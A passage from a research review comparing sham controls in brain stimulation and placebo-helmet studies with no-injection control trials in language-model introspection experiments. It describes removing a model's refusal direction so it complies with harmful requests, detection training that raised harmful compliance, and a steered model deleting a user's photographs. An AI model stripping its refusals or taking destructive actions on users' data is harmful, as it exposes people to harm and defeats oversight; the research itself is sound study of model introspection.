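This comparison also has a weakness, because Gordon and colleagues chose the group for its difference from the sham group, so actual treatment was almost bound to predict the outcome well there. Their second dataset provides a fairer test. It came from a similar experiment in the same laboratory, with the same task and 149 usable participants. When they analyzed all the groups together, belief had no detectable effect on mind-wandering (a Bayes factor of 0.2), so the original finding about belief did not replicate.

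The question remains open for depression because Gordon and colleagues studied only mind-wandering. A researcher can avoid the problem of cause and effect by controlling what each person believes, instead of asking them afterwards. Several studies of implanted stimulators have come close to this.

### Implanted stimulators

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon implants electrodes deep in the brain and connects them to a pulse generator under the skin of the chest. The natural sham is to implant the whole device and leave it switched off. Patients in the sham group then have the same operation, scars and follow-up visits as those who receive stimulation.

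Brain stimulation gives patients many reasons to expect a benefit. Mollica, Greben and colleagues (2023), in *Placebo Effects and Neuromodulation*, mention elaborate equipment, long conversations with doctors and media coverage, all of which can strengthen placebo effects. *Placebo Effects in Neurological Diseases* adds that placebo responses in Parkinson's disease are stronger when the procedure is more invasive.

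Two trials in severe depression tested how much of the benefit remains when patients don't know whether the stimulator is on. In *Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (2017), Holtzheimer and colleagues assigned 60 patients to six months of stimulation and 30 to six months with the device off. The response rate, the share of patients whose depression eased by a set amount, was 20% with stimulation and 17% without. In *A Randomized Sham-Controlled Trial of Deep Brain Stimulation* (2015), a smaller trial, Dougherty and colleagues stimulated a different brain area. After 16 weeks, 3 of 15 patients in the active group had responded, compared with 2 of 14 in the sham group.

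Without a sham group, a 20% response rate might have looked like a modest success in patients who had not responded to other treatments. But these trials were too small to show that stimulation does nothing. The larger trial's results are compatible with anything from a 13-point advantage for the sham to a 20-point advantage for stimulation. After the blinded phase, everyone received stimulation, and about half of the patients were responders after two years. The benefit may have needed time to develop, or the doctors may have found better settings. Patients also knew by then that the device was on, and no sham group remained for comparison.

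Few patients in the sham groups recovered, even after brain surgery and months of hoping that the device was working. Those who did may have improved for other reasons, since severe depression sometimes lifts by itself. Mollica and colleagues point out that only an untreated group could separate the effect of expectation from spontaneous improvement.

Patients can tell that a stimulator is off if they feel no side effects. Mercado, Constantoyannis and colleagues (2006), in *Expectation and the Placebo Effect in Parkinson’s Disease Patients*, noted that some of their patients knew almost immediately when their stimulator was switched on. The investigator therefore always turned it on briefly before pressing the on or off button at random, so that every patient could feel stimulation start in every condition.

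Mercado and colleagues tested ten patients who had gone 12 hours without stimulation or medication. Each patient went through four conditions in random order: the stimulator was on or off, and the patient either knew which or did not. Nobody received false information. After 15 minutes, an examiner who did not know the condition scored the patient's movement on a standard scale, where higher scores mean worse symptoms.

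| | Patient knew | Patient did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulator off | 50.7 | 47.6 |
| Stimulator on | 30.6 | 34.5 |

Stimulation improved the average score by 13.1 points when patients did not know whether the stimulator was on and by 20.1 points when they did. Mercado and colleagues attribute the extra 7 points, about a third of the larger improvement, to expectation. Patients moved better when they knew the stimulator was on and worse when they knew it was off. The worsening is a nocebo effect, in which expecting harm makes symptoms worse.

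We should not put much weight on the exact size of the effect. With ten patients, the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). An examiner might also have picked up clues from patients who knew whether the stimulator was on. Still, the stimulator had a large effect even when patients were blind, so belief only changed the size of a real benefit.

Other researchers went further and lied to patients. *Role of expectations in clinical outcomes after deep brain stimulation* (Mameli, Zirone and colleagues, 2023) reviews four experiments, including one in which Pollo and colleagues cut the current to a fifth of its usual level in seven patients. On one occasion they warned the patients that their movement would get worse, and on another they said nothing would change. Half an hour later, the patients' hands moved more slowly when they had been warned.

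Keitel, Ferrea and colleagues (2013), in *Expectation Modulates the Effect of Deep Brain Stimulation*, studied 24 patients whose main symptom was tremor. Before turning the stimulator back on, a doctor told the patient that the new settings would greatly improve movement, make it much worse, or have no effect, but the settings were always the patient's normal ones. An accelerometer on the hand measured tremor, so no examiner had to judge it.

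On average, what the doctor said made no significant difference to tremor. Keitel and colleagues then counted the patients whose tremor changed by at least 10% from the neutral condition. Among 20 patients on medication, 8 improved by that much after the good news and 5 got worse by that much after the bad news. These people may have responded to suggestion, but tremor also varies from one half-hour to the next, so some patients would cross the 10% threshold in each direction even if nobody had told them anything. The team would have needed to measure tremor twice under the same instruction to find out how many.

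The neutral condition is also not entirely neutral, because being told that a stimulator will have no effect is bad news for a patient who relies on it. Off medication, patients' average tremor was slightly higher after the neutral message than after the doctor predicted that tremor would get worse, although the differences were well within chance.

An earlier experiment by Keitel's group, also with 24 patients, had a somewhat clearer result. Mameli and colleagues report that patients off medication rotated their arms faster after an encouraging message than after a discouraging one, but neither speed differed significantly from that after a neutral message. Together, the four Parkinson's experiments suggest that what patients are told can change how well some of them move, but the effect is fairly small and does not appear for every symptom.

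### Devices that do nothing

All of these experiments involved a working stimulator. Researchers have also studied devices with no plausible effect on the brain to see how much suggestion can do on its own.

The best-known example is a helmet that the neuroscientist Michael Persinger used to apply weak magnetic fields to the head. He and his colleagues reported that it could make people feel that someone else was in the room, and by some accounts it worked on up to 80% of the general population. The claim was surprising because the fields were about a million times weaker than those used in TMS.

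Granqvist, Fredrikson and colleagues (2005), in *Sensed presence and mystical experiences are predicted by suggestibility*, tested 89 people to see whether a magnetic field produces such experiences. Some received the field and others a sham, and neither the participants nor the experimenters who dealt with them knew which. The field had no detectable effect, either in the group as a whole or among people who seemed especially suggestible. Participants still reported unusual experiences, and these reports were more common among people who easily became absorbed in experiences, had signs of unusual temporal lobe activity, or leaned toward a "new age" lifestyle.

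The Skeptic's Dictionary quotes Granqvist's explanation of the earlier findings, which is that suggestible people would "pick up on cues from the experimenter" if the experimenter knew who was receiving the field. His own study fits this explanation because it shows that the reports did not depend on the field, but it does not show that leaked cues produced the original results. The personality measures are also indirect. Someone with a new age outlook might be more open to suggestion, or might have the same odd sensations as anyone else in a dark, quiet room and be more ready to call them a presence.

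Persinger replied that the Swedish study was not an accurate replication, according to Mind Hacks' *Ghosts in the machine* (2004). The Swedish Research Council's *Magnetism does not cause paranormal experiences* (2004) had described the apparatus as identical to the one in earlier studies. The two sides continued the argument in print the following year. *Experimental Facilitation of the Sensed Presence* (2006), a re-analysis of 19 experiments, concluded, contrary to Granqvist, that the pattern of the field, not suggestibility, predicted the experiences.

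Persinger's objection could explain why the field had no effect in Sweden, since a small timing fault might matter if the effect depended on a precise pattern, but it cannot explain why people in the sham group also had experiences. Re-analyzing old experiments does not settle the dispute either. If experimenters in the original studies gave away which field was on, the data would reflect those cues, and the pattern of the field would seem to predict the reports. A new double-blind experiment with a field that both sides had approved beforehand would be much more convincing.

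Later researchers used the helmet without the magnetic field. In *An EEG study on the effects of induced spiritual experiences*, participants wore a placebo version and were told at different times that it was on or off. This information made no difference to the experiences they reported. People who believed in the helmet's powers, or who scored high on absorption and paranormal belief, reported more experiences. The general setting and the person's outlook therefore seem to have mattered more than whether the person thought the device was on at that moment.

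Another team, led by Maij, had people wear a converted skateboard helmet for 15 minutes while blindfolded and listening to white noise. ScienceAlert reports that 78.5% felt weak bodily sensations and 30.1% strong ones. One participant, quoted in PsyPost's *Fake God Helmet can elicit extraordinary experiences especially among spiritual people*, described floating off the chair while a dark figure whispered in their ear.

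The weak sensations included itches, dizziness and sleepiness, which many people would notice if they sat blindfolded for 15 minutes. Most of the participants had also been drinking. Maij and colleagues found no evidence that alcohol made people more responsive, but only 7.4% had taken neither alcohol nor drugs that day, so there were few sober people to compare with. The dark figure is harder to explain as an ordinary bodily sensation. It shows that some people can have, or at least report, a vivid and complex experience without stimulation.

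The nearest human equivalent of a no-injection trial comes from *Simulated Thought Insertion* (2016). Olson, Landry and colleagues told 60 people that a fake brain scanner could read and influence their thoughts. In one task, participants chose a number and the machine appeared to guess it. In the other, the machine appeared to put a number into their heads. The researchers used a magic trick to make both tasks convincing.

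Participants felt less control over their choice and took longer to decide when they thought the scanner was influencing them. A second study found the same. Some people described an unknown source directing them toward a particular number. Because the choice was free in both tasks, people's beliefs about the machine must have changed what they felt. Researchers give language models a similar story when they tell them about injected thoughts, but we can't assume that models respond as people do.

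Olson and colleagues told their participants a false story and also gave them false proof that the machine worked. It seemed to name the number a participant had just chosen, so believing in it was reasonable. A patient gets no such demonstration during a sham trial, though earlier trials in which real current produced a strange feeling may serve the same purpose.

### Why mapping produces so few false reports

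Fox and Parvizi's patients reported an effect on only 6.9% of sham trials, which may seem low when a skateboard helmet can make someone feel that they are floating. Part of the contrast arises because this figure is a share of trials, while the figures for helmets and sham electrodes are shares of people. Eleven of the 44 mapping patients (25%) gave at least one false report, almost the same share as the 5 of 21 in the first trigeminal nerve experiment.

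The match is partly a coincidence. The mapping patients had several sham trials each, and some of their errors were probably after-effects of real current, which people in a sham-only group could not have had. The share falls to 16% without the four reports that a less strict count might exclude. Even so, the gap between mapping and other settings is much smaller than 6.9% and 78.5% suggest.

Duration explains much of the remaining difference. If a person has a noticeable twinge or stray feeling every five minutes on average, the chance of at least one is about 3% in the ten seconds or so around a mapping trial and about 95% in 15 minutes under a helmet. A longer session also gives an expectation time to build. Someone waiting for a presence can gradually read more into a creak or a change in their breathing, whereas a mapping patient has to answer within seconds.

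The questions also differ between mapping and studies of the magnetic helmet. In mapping, the question "Did you notice anything?" does not name an experience, so a patient who says yes has to describe it without help. The helmet studies looked for particular experiences, such as a presence in the room, and a participant who knows this can more easily find something that fits. The false reports in mapping were mostly simple, as we would expect if the question supplied no content.

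The participants also differed. Fox and Parvizi's patients were in the hospital because of their seizures, and many had little reason to expect a mystical experience. People who volunteer for a "God Helmet" study may be unusually interested in having such an experience, so the traits that predicted reports in those studies could be more common among them than among surgical patients. Nobody has tested this by giving both groups the same measure of suggestibility.

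Finally, a mapping patient has a strong reason to be accurate, because the surgeon may use the answers to decide which tissue to remove, and a false report could lead to a worse decision. A person in a helmet study loses nothing by describing a faint impression as a presence. Patients in a depression trial have a great deal at stake, but they hope to improve. High stakes should reduce false reports only when patients understand that a false yes could harm them.

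These differences limit where the 6.9% applies. If a researcher leaves the current on for ten minutes and then asks specifically whether the patient's mood has improved, the session is more like a treatment trial, and the false positive rate from two-second pulses would be too low a benchmark. The researcher needs shams that last ten minutes and end with the same question.

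## Running no-injection trials in language models

To run a no-injection trial, a researcher sets the injection strength to zero. The researcher does not need to imitate an injection, because a language model cannot feel its skin tingle or hear a machine click. The model processes the same text as in a real trial, so its answer can differ only because of the vector or the random choice of tokens. No surgical sham is this exact, because a patient's brain is never in quite the same state twice. The harder tasks are scoring the answers and interpreting a "no" from a model that may have learned to say it by habit.

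### Lindsey's protocol

Each trial in Lindsey's main experiment is a short scripted conversation. It opens with the researcher's explanation, and the script also supplies the model's reply, "Ok." The injection starts at the blank line before the words "Trial 1", which introduce the question, so the model processes the explanation without any injection.

Lindsey made vectors for 50 random words, including dust, origami, sadness and bread. He ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, with concepts drawn from this list. The model usually didn't notice a weak injection, while a very strong one dominated its answer. With the "vegetables" vector at high strength, for example, the model wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best for Claude Opus 4.1.

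Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, was the judge, and it also accepted concepts closely related to the right one. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, or roughly 10 out of 50. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%.

### Zero false positives in 100 trials

Lindsey ran 100 no-injection trials on each production model (the Claude models Anthropic had released) and found no false positives. A model that gave false reports on 3% of trials would have about a 5% chance of producing none in 100, so the true rate is probably below 3%. At 6.9%, the rate among Fox and Parvizi's patients, the chance would be less than one in a thousand.

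The 20% success rate and the zero false-positive rate use different standards. Any yes on a no-injection trial counts as a false positive, but a yes on an injection trial counts as a success only if the model then names the right concept. The 20% may therefore understate the hit rate, and the comparison, if anything, underrates the model.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two of the largest open models and also found no false positives. However, they ran only 30 no-injection trials on Qwen3-235B and 50 on Llama 3.1 405B, compared with 61,575 and 26,272 injection trials. Thirty trials without an error are compatible with a true false-positive rate of almost 10%. Although surgeons have good reasons to run few sham trials, researchers can run thousands of no-injection trials on a language model.

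Running more no-injection trials would not help much if they all used the same prompt, because a small change in wording can cause false reports. Macar and colleagues numbered their trials from 1 to 10 in the prompt and got no false positives from Gemma3-27B. Outside that range, some numbers caused systematic false reports, and "Trial 30" reliably led the model to claim that it detected apples. Sham trials in a brain mapping session have the opposite problem, because each comes at a different moment and nobody can repeat one exactly.

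### Where false positives occur

Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" versions of the Claude models, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, with less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty. Some of these often claimed to detect injected thoughts when nothing had been injected. The helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 named apples and elephants most often, along with umbrellas, carousels and the color blue.

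Lederman and Mahowald found that models also guess "apple" when there is a real injection. It made up 74.8% of Qwen3-235B's wrong guesses and was Llama's most common wrong guess too. When asked to "Name a word", Qwen chooses "apple" with 97% probability. The model seems to default to this word when it has to name something and has no better information. Neither "apple" nor "elephant" is among Lindsey's 50 concepts, so these guesses could not count as successes.

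A model with a high false positive rate can still detect injected concepts. The helpful-only versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus succeeded on injection trials significantly more often than they gave false positives.

Base models did worse, and none that Lindsey tested named the injected concept more often than it gave a false positive. That comparison is demanding because a model has to name the concept to succeed on an injection trial, but only has to say yes to give a false positive on a no-injection trial. But the base version of Gemma3-27B also failed Macar and colleagues' easier test, which compares how often a model says yes with and without an injection.

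To find out when this changes, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers have published copies from each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning follows the base stage and teaches the model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then uses pairs of answers to teach the model to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The last stage is reinforcement learning.

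The base and supervised fine-tuned versions both had high false positive rates. After supervised fine-tuning, the hit rate was 11.5 percentage points below the false positive rate. This may be partly because Macar and colleagues' judge counted incoherent answers as "no", and only injections garble answers. After DPO, the false positive rate fell to about zero, and the hit rate was 9.8 points above it.

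Macar and colleagues then ran their own short training on the fine-tuned version, using 5,000 pairs of answers. After standard DPO, the hit rate was 14.4 points above the false positive rate. This gap shrank to 0.6 points when they shuffled which answer in each pair was labelled as better, and training the model to imitate only the better answers did not help either. Pairs about code alone still produced a gap of 8.3 points, so the subject of the pairs mattered less than the comparison. That makes it unlikely that the model simply learned to answer questions about its thoughts, but nobody has explained why preferences about code should help it detect an injection.

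### Accuracy or a habit of denial

A model that always said no would never give a false positive. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added vectors for pain, sadness and fear to open models while they did ordinary tasks, then asked what had changed. Qwen2.5-32B answered in all 17,640 reports that nothing had changed, so its false positive rate and hit rate were both zero.

The vectors were strong enough to have measurable effects. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, distinguished pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy just before the model wrote its report. The pain vector also affected the model's choices. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials with the pain vector and at most 29% with the sadness vector.

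Claude Opus 4.1 cannot be answering purely by habit, because it sometimes said yes with an injection and never did without one. The injection may, however, simply push it toward "yes." Habit may also explain some of its misses. In one of Lindsey's trials with the "ocean" vector, a model denied detecting a thought and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Macar and colleagues suspected that the habit comes from training models to refuse harmful requests. For each layer they computed a refusal direction, r, which is the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They then changed the activations h to

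h′ = h − w(h·r / ‖r‖²)r

The term after the minus sign is the part of h along r, multiplied by a weight w. Setting w = 1 removes that part completely. The researchers tuned the weights so that the model would comply with harmful requests but still write coherently.

With the refusal direction removed, Gemma3-27B's hit rate at injection strength 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. The share of injection trials on which the model also named the right concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%.

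Comparing both models at strength 2 inflates the apparent gain from removing refusal. Macar and colleagues chose that strength because the altered model became incoherent at higher ones, but the original model does better at strength 4, where it detected about 38% of injections with no false positives. Compared with that result, removing refusal raises the hit rate by about 26 percentage points instead of 53.

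Since both rates rose, the model may have needed less evidence to answer yes, without getting better at telling injection trials from no-injection trials. If so, its original threshold prevented false positives but also caused many misses. A patient who reports only unmistakable sensations would likewise avoid false positives in sham trials but miss many real stimulations.

In a second experiment, Macar and colleagues trained five models on about 1,000 pairs of answers in which the preferred answer affirmed having internal states and the other denied it. Hit rates rose in most of the models while false positives stayed near zero. Training on pairs in which the preferred answer had an emotional style also produced more yes answers, but false positives rose sharply. Being more willing to talk about feelings is therefore not enough to explain the improvement.

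Macar and colleagues also found components inside Gemma3-27B that push the answer toward "No" by default and become less active when a vector is injected. When they reset the strongest of these components to their no-injection values during injection trials, the hit rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the values from injection trials into trials with no vector, the model reported a thought up to 25.1% of the time. An injection can thus override the default "No", but the model misses the injection when its effect is too small.

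Other models show signs of detecting injections that they deny in their answers. Lederman and Mahowald found that when Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B denied an injection, the odds of "yes" over "no" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on trials with no injection. Later layers then lowered those odds. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its hit rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

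On a yes-or-no question, a model that habitually answers "no" can be right on every control trial without detecting anything. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) instead asked the model to choose whether the researcher had injected a thought, manipulated the prompt to make it talk about a certain word, or done nothing. In three sets of results, models correctly recognized 100%, 66.1% and 43.0% of the trials in which nothing had been done, where guessing would give 33%. A model with a low false positive rate on the yes-or-no question may therefore have a higher one when "no" is not the obvious default.

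### Models trained to detect injections

Researchers can also train a model directly to detect injected concepts. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open models on 500 concepts. In half of the detection examples, the model had to report an injected concept. In another quarter, the prompt hinted at a different concept from the injected one. The remaining quarter had either random noise or no injection, so that the model also learned to say no when no concept was injected.

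The researchers then tested the seven trained models on 121 new concepts. The best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named 71.2% of the concepts. None of the seven gave a false positive on trials with no injection.

That zero false positive rate depended on the details of the injection. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained and tested Gemma 2 9B with injections a quarter of the way through its layers, it reported an injection on every trial, including those without one. Its false positive rate was 4% to 6% in a test that varied which token received the vector. Training also raised Qwen2.5-32B's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23%, even with no vector present.

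If a model can be trained to detect injections, the information needed for an accurate report is available inside it, but the model might not report it without that training. The trained skill can also be narrow. Gemma 2 9B detected vectors made by other methods when they pointed in roughly the same direction as those in its training, but mostly missed the rest. Fonseca Rivera and Africa concluded that it had learned to recognize certain directions rather than to notice anything unusual.

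Trained models are also useful for checking a negative result. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight open models on several kinds of internal change and found that none could report them better than chance. An insensitive test would have given the same result. But a model he had trained to report such changes correctly classified all 100 intervention trials and all 100 shams, which shows that the test could detect this ability in a model that had it.

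### Later counts

Lindsey ran his tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they do not cover the company's later models. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of no-injection trials on six models that accept images, including two from the Qwen3.5 family released in 2026. On each trial, the model saw a picture and gave three short answers: the main object in the picture, whether there was an injected thought, and what the thought was.

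Gemma-3-27B reported an injection on 3 of 972 no-injection trials (0.3%). It detected 44.7% of injected concepts, and on 34.7% of injection trials it named the concept as a thought without claiming to see it. The table gives the share of injection trials on which each model answered yes, whether or not it named the concept.

| Model | False positives | Said yes with a concept injected |
|---|---|---|
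| Gemma-3-27B | 3 of 972 | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 of 51 | 28.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 of 151 | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 of 151 | 61.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 28 of 151 | 30.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 150 of 151 | 8.7% |

Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B never reported an injection on no-injection trials. When there was an injection, Qwen3-VL-8B usually reported it, but Qwen3.5-4B almost never did. A model with a high hit rate may still fail to identify the concept. Qwen3-VL-8B named the right one on fewer than 5% of injection trials. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did so on 10%, so the newer models did not outperform the older Gemma.

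InternVL3.5-8B's rates of yes answers with and without an injection come from different pictures, so the much higher rate without one may be misleading. All of the injection trials in the table used a plain gray image, while the false positives came from pictures of objects. Shown an apple, the model reported the injected thought "ripe", and shown a dog, it reported "happy". It gave no false reports on the gray image. A no-injection trial is an exact control only for injection trials with the same input, so the 150 false reports are of little use in interpreting the 8.7% rate on injection trials.

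These errors resemble the lingering smells that Fox and Parvizi's patients reported. The picture probably did activate "ripe" in the model, but the model misidentified the source. Gemma-3-27B made the same mistake on 93% of object pictures when Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues reworded the prompt.

### Carry-over from earlier turns

Starting a new conversation for every trial removes the after-effects of earlier trials, but each conversation can still contain earlier turns. In Lindsey's script, the model's only earlier turn is "Ok.", which doesn't hint at an injection. Lederman and Mahowald replaced it with a concept word such as "Bread.", so the model appeared to have said something odd for no reason. Neither of their models gave a false positive on no-injection trials.

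When an injection was present, the stray word helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection, because seeing the word gave them part of the answer. Qwen3-235B's rate of correct naming rose by up to 17.7 points, and its detection rate by up to 11.4.

A longer earlier turn can affect the model's report more. In Ferrara's pain study, the model wrote a whole answer with a vector applied before he asked what had changed. In an extra condition, he asked the same question about the same altered answer with the vector removed, which is close to a surgical sham given soon after a strong stimulation. At the highest strength of the fear vector, Llama-3.1-8B reported a "non-emotional push" on 20 of 120 trials with the vector removed and on 15 of 120 with it present. Its false positive rate on ordinary shams was below 1%. Without the extra condition, those 15 reports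 would have looked like detection, but the altered text was enough to produce them.

### What the judge knows

Because the question is scripted, a model doesn't get the leading follow-ups that an unblinded examiner might ask a patient. Scoring the answers can still introduce bias.

Lindsey's judge had separate instructions for deciding whether the model had claimed to notice a thought and whether it had identified the concept. For the first decision, it saw only the question and the answer. For the second, it also saw the injected word and could accept anything closely related. For example, with the "secrecy" vector, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought "perhaps related to concealment, hiddenness, or privacy". Most people would accept that, but a judge that has seen the target may also accept looser matches. A no-injection trial has no target to match, so looser matching can raise the success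 rate without affecting the false positive rate.

One way to keep a judge from favoring the correct option is to hide it among wrong ones. In a different experiment, Lindsey gave the judge the model's answer and ten words, including the injected concept, and asked which word was most closely related to the answer. The judge was not told which word was correct, and guessing would succeed only 10% of the time.

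Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues limited the judge's discretion by asking the model for one-word answers. A program then checked whether each answer was closer in meaning to the injected concept than to any of the other 149. When they scored the answers against unrelated concepts instead, the success rate was zero, so the program was not just accepting vague answers. A person who did not know how the answers had been scored checked 307 of them and was stricter than the program, but scoring by two language models changed the identification rates by no more than three points.

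### Choosing the layer and strength

Lindsey's 20% comes from the best of many combinations of layer and strength. Trying several combinations is reasonable because nobody knows in advance where an injection will work, but some will do well by luck, and the best one is likely to be among them.

Suppose a model reports an injection on 10% of trials whether or not there is one. If a researcher tries 20 settings of layer and strength with 50 injection trials each and reports only the best, that setting's hit rate will be about 19% on average. The false positive rate will stay near 10%, because layer and strength make no difference when nothing is injected, so the model will appear to detect injections even though it doesn't.

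This could have made Claude Opus 4.1's 20% too high, but it could not have produced the whole result, because a model that never says yes by mistake has no mistaken yeses to select. Lindsey later tested the chosen setting on several new lists of words, including countries, verbs and famous people. The model had some success in every category and did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", so the ability was not limited to the original 50 words.

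A cleaner method is to choose the settings on one group of concepts and measure the hit rate on another. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested 35 settings (seven layers at five strengths each) on 50 concepts. At the best setting, Gemma-3-27B correctly identified 38.0% of those concepts as injected thoughts. They then used that setting on 100 new concepts, and the rate was 33.0%. The drop is small enough to be chance, but 33.0% is the fairer estimate because the new concepts were not used to choose the setting. The rate for all 150 concepts, 34.7%, includes the 50 that were.

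In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models which of ten tokens had received an injection, and included clean trials on which "none" was correct. They used non-overlapping groups of tokens for calibration, training, validation and the final test, so a model could not do well on the test just because the researchers had tuned the experiment to those particular tokens.

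Choosing which answers to count can have the same effect as choosing a setting. Lederman and Mahowald calculated their detection rates only from coherent answers, and kept only strengths at which peak detection was at least 25%. If an injection garbles 60 of 100 answers and the model says yes in 20 of the other 40, the hit rate is 50% by their method and 20% if garbled answers count as misses. No-injection trials rarely produce garbled answers, so the rate of yes answers in those trials hardly differs between the two methods. A researcher should therefore decide how to treat garbled answers before moving to the new concepts, and report how many there were.

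## Choosing what to tell the model before the trial

In an injection experiment, the model learns about the experiment mainly from the prompt. The researcher can say nothing about injections, mention that they are possible, state how often they happen, or explain how a model might notice one. Each choice can raise the hit rate, the false positive rate, or both. Lindsey tried only one or a few prompts in each experiment and warned that his results probably depend on them. Other researchers have since compared dozens of prompts.

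### Saying nothing about injections

Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment. The model said yes on 20% of trials without an injection and on 42% with one. If each rate comes from 50 trials, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance, so the injection probably affected the answers. But only 2 of the 50 injection trials suggested any awareness of the concept. In one, with the "amphitheaters" vector, the model described grand halls made of "pure cognitive structure". In the other, with "memories", it mentioned "different textures of remembering".

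The model made fewer false reports after reading the full explanation of injected thoughts, with none in 100 trials, even though the explanation suggests something to report. This is probably because the question is much broader without the explanation. Almost anything could count as unusual, including the question itself, whereas "someone has injected a thought about a specific word" is a narrow and strange claim.

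Macar and colleagues saw a similar pattern in two open models, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B. When they asked about anything unusual without mentioning injections, they got more false positives and fewer hits than with Lindsey's wording.

Lindsey also asked two open-ended questions, "What are you thinking about?" and "What's going on in your mind?" Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 named the injected concept significantly more often than the other models. Because the answers aren't yes or no, the closest equivalent of a false positive is naming the concept without an injection. Lindsey considers success on these questions less impressive because the injection could simply make the model more likely to mention the concept.

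Asking the question without explanation is still right if the researcher wants to know whether a model would notice tampering it hadn't been warned about. The content of the answers then matters more than how often the model says yes.

### Mentioning the possibility

Lindsey's main prompt asks about injected thoughts, which might give the model a pretext for writing about the injected concept. If the "bread" vector pushes the model toward writing about bread, the easiest way to do so is to claim that it detects a thought about bread.

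To test this, Lindsey added a sentence inviting the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could mention bread whether it said yes or no. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 18% of 50 trials, close to the 20% with the original prompt. If the pretext explained most of the successes, the rate should have fallen much further. However, 9 successes in 50 are compatible with a true rate between about 10% and 31%, so the pretext could still explain some of the successes.

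Macar and colleagues compared seven prompts, keeping the injections the same.

| Prompt | What the researchers told or asked the model | Result compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Injections happen on half of trials; do you detect one? | No false positives, moderate hit rate |
| Alternative | If not, name a concept of your choice | Still no false positives, moderate hit rate |
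| Anti-reward | Detection earns a reward, but naming any concept costs a penalty | Still no false positives, moderate hit rate |
| Skeptical | Injections happen on only 20% of trials; be conservative | Still no false positives, moderate hit rate |
| Structured | Answer in a fixed format, "Detection: Yes/No" | Fewer hits in Gemma3-27B but not in Qwen3-235B |
| Unprompted | Do you notice anything unusual? | More false positives, fewer hits |
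| Hints | Injections are like "strong associations" or a word "on the tip of your tongue" | More false positives, fewer hits |

The anti-reward prompt is a stricter test of the pretext than Lindsey's extra sentence because it penalizes mentioning the concept. Both models still detected injections at a moderate rate.

Macar and colleagues do not explain why the fixed format suppressed detection in Gemma3-27B. It may make the model answer too early. In a free-form answer with the "chocolate" vector injected, the model wrote "Oh... oh wow. Okay." before it said yes. Writing an exclamation may make the model more likely to report something strange, and the fixed format doesn't allow one. If so, part of the free-form hit rate comes from the model reacting to its own opening words.

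The hints probably caused false positives because they describe ordinary processing. Any prompt gives a language model strong associations, so a model could accurately say yes to that description. The drop in hits is harder to explain. If the hints had only made the models more likely to say yes, hits should have risen too. Instead, the models became worse at telling the two kinds of trial apart.

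### Stating how often injections happen

Over a long session, a patient can get some idea of how often the current has an effect, but a model that starts a new conversation for every trial can rely only on the rate stated in the prompt, even if that rate is false.

A model should take a stated injection rate into account when judging whether an injection occurred. Suppose the evidence inside the model on one trial favors an injection by 2 to 1. If injections happen on half of trials, the odds of an injection stay at 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If they happen on 20% of trials, the odds start at 1 to 4 and the evidence raises them to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. At a rate of 80%, the probability is 89%. A model that answers yes whenever an injection is more likely than not would therefore answer no at a stated rate of 20% and yes at 50% or 80%, on the same evidence.

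The stated rate should therefore change only the criterion, which is how much evidence a subject needs before saying yes, and not sensitivity. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (November 2026) tested this with a different judgment, whether a person or an AI had written a German text. He used six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In some prompts, he told the models that about 20% or about 80% of the texts in the study came from an AI.

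Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the starting odds by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal judge would multiply its odds of answering "AI" by 16 for every text. The base models reacted too weakly, with average factors between about 1.2 and 4. After post-training, five of the six overreacted, with factors from about 39 to more than 50,000. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, hardly changed. Post-trained models also gave more extreme probabilities in general, which accounts for part of the overreaction.

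The shift also depended on word order. For Gemma 3 4B after post-training, naming the human share before the AI share roughly halved it, measured in log-odds.

Changing the stated rate mainly affected the criterion, as theory predicts. In the 14 comparisons where the models gave reasonably varied answers at both stated rates, the criterion moved reliably every time and sensitivity only 3 times. Across all 72 comparisons, sensitivity changed somewhat more often, but in no consistent direction.

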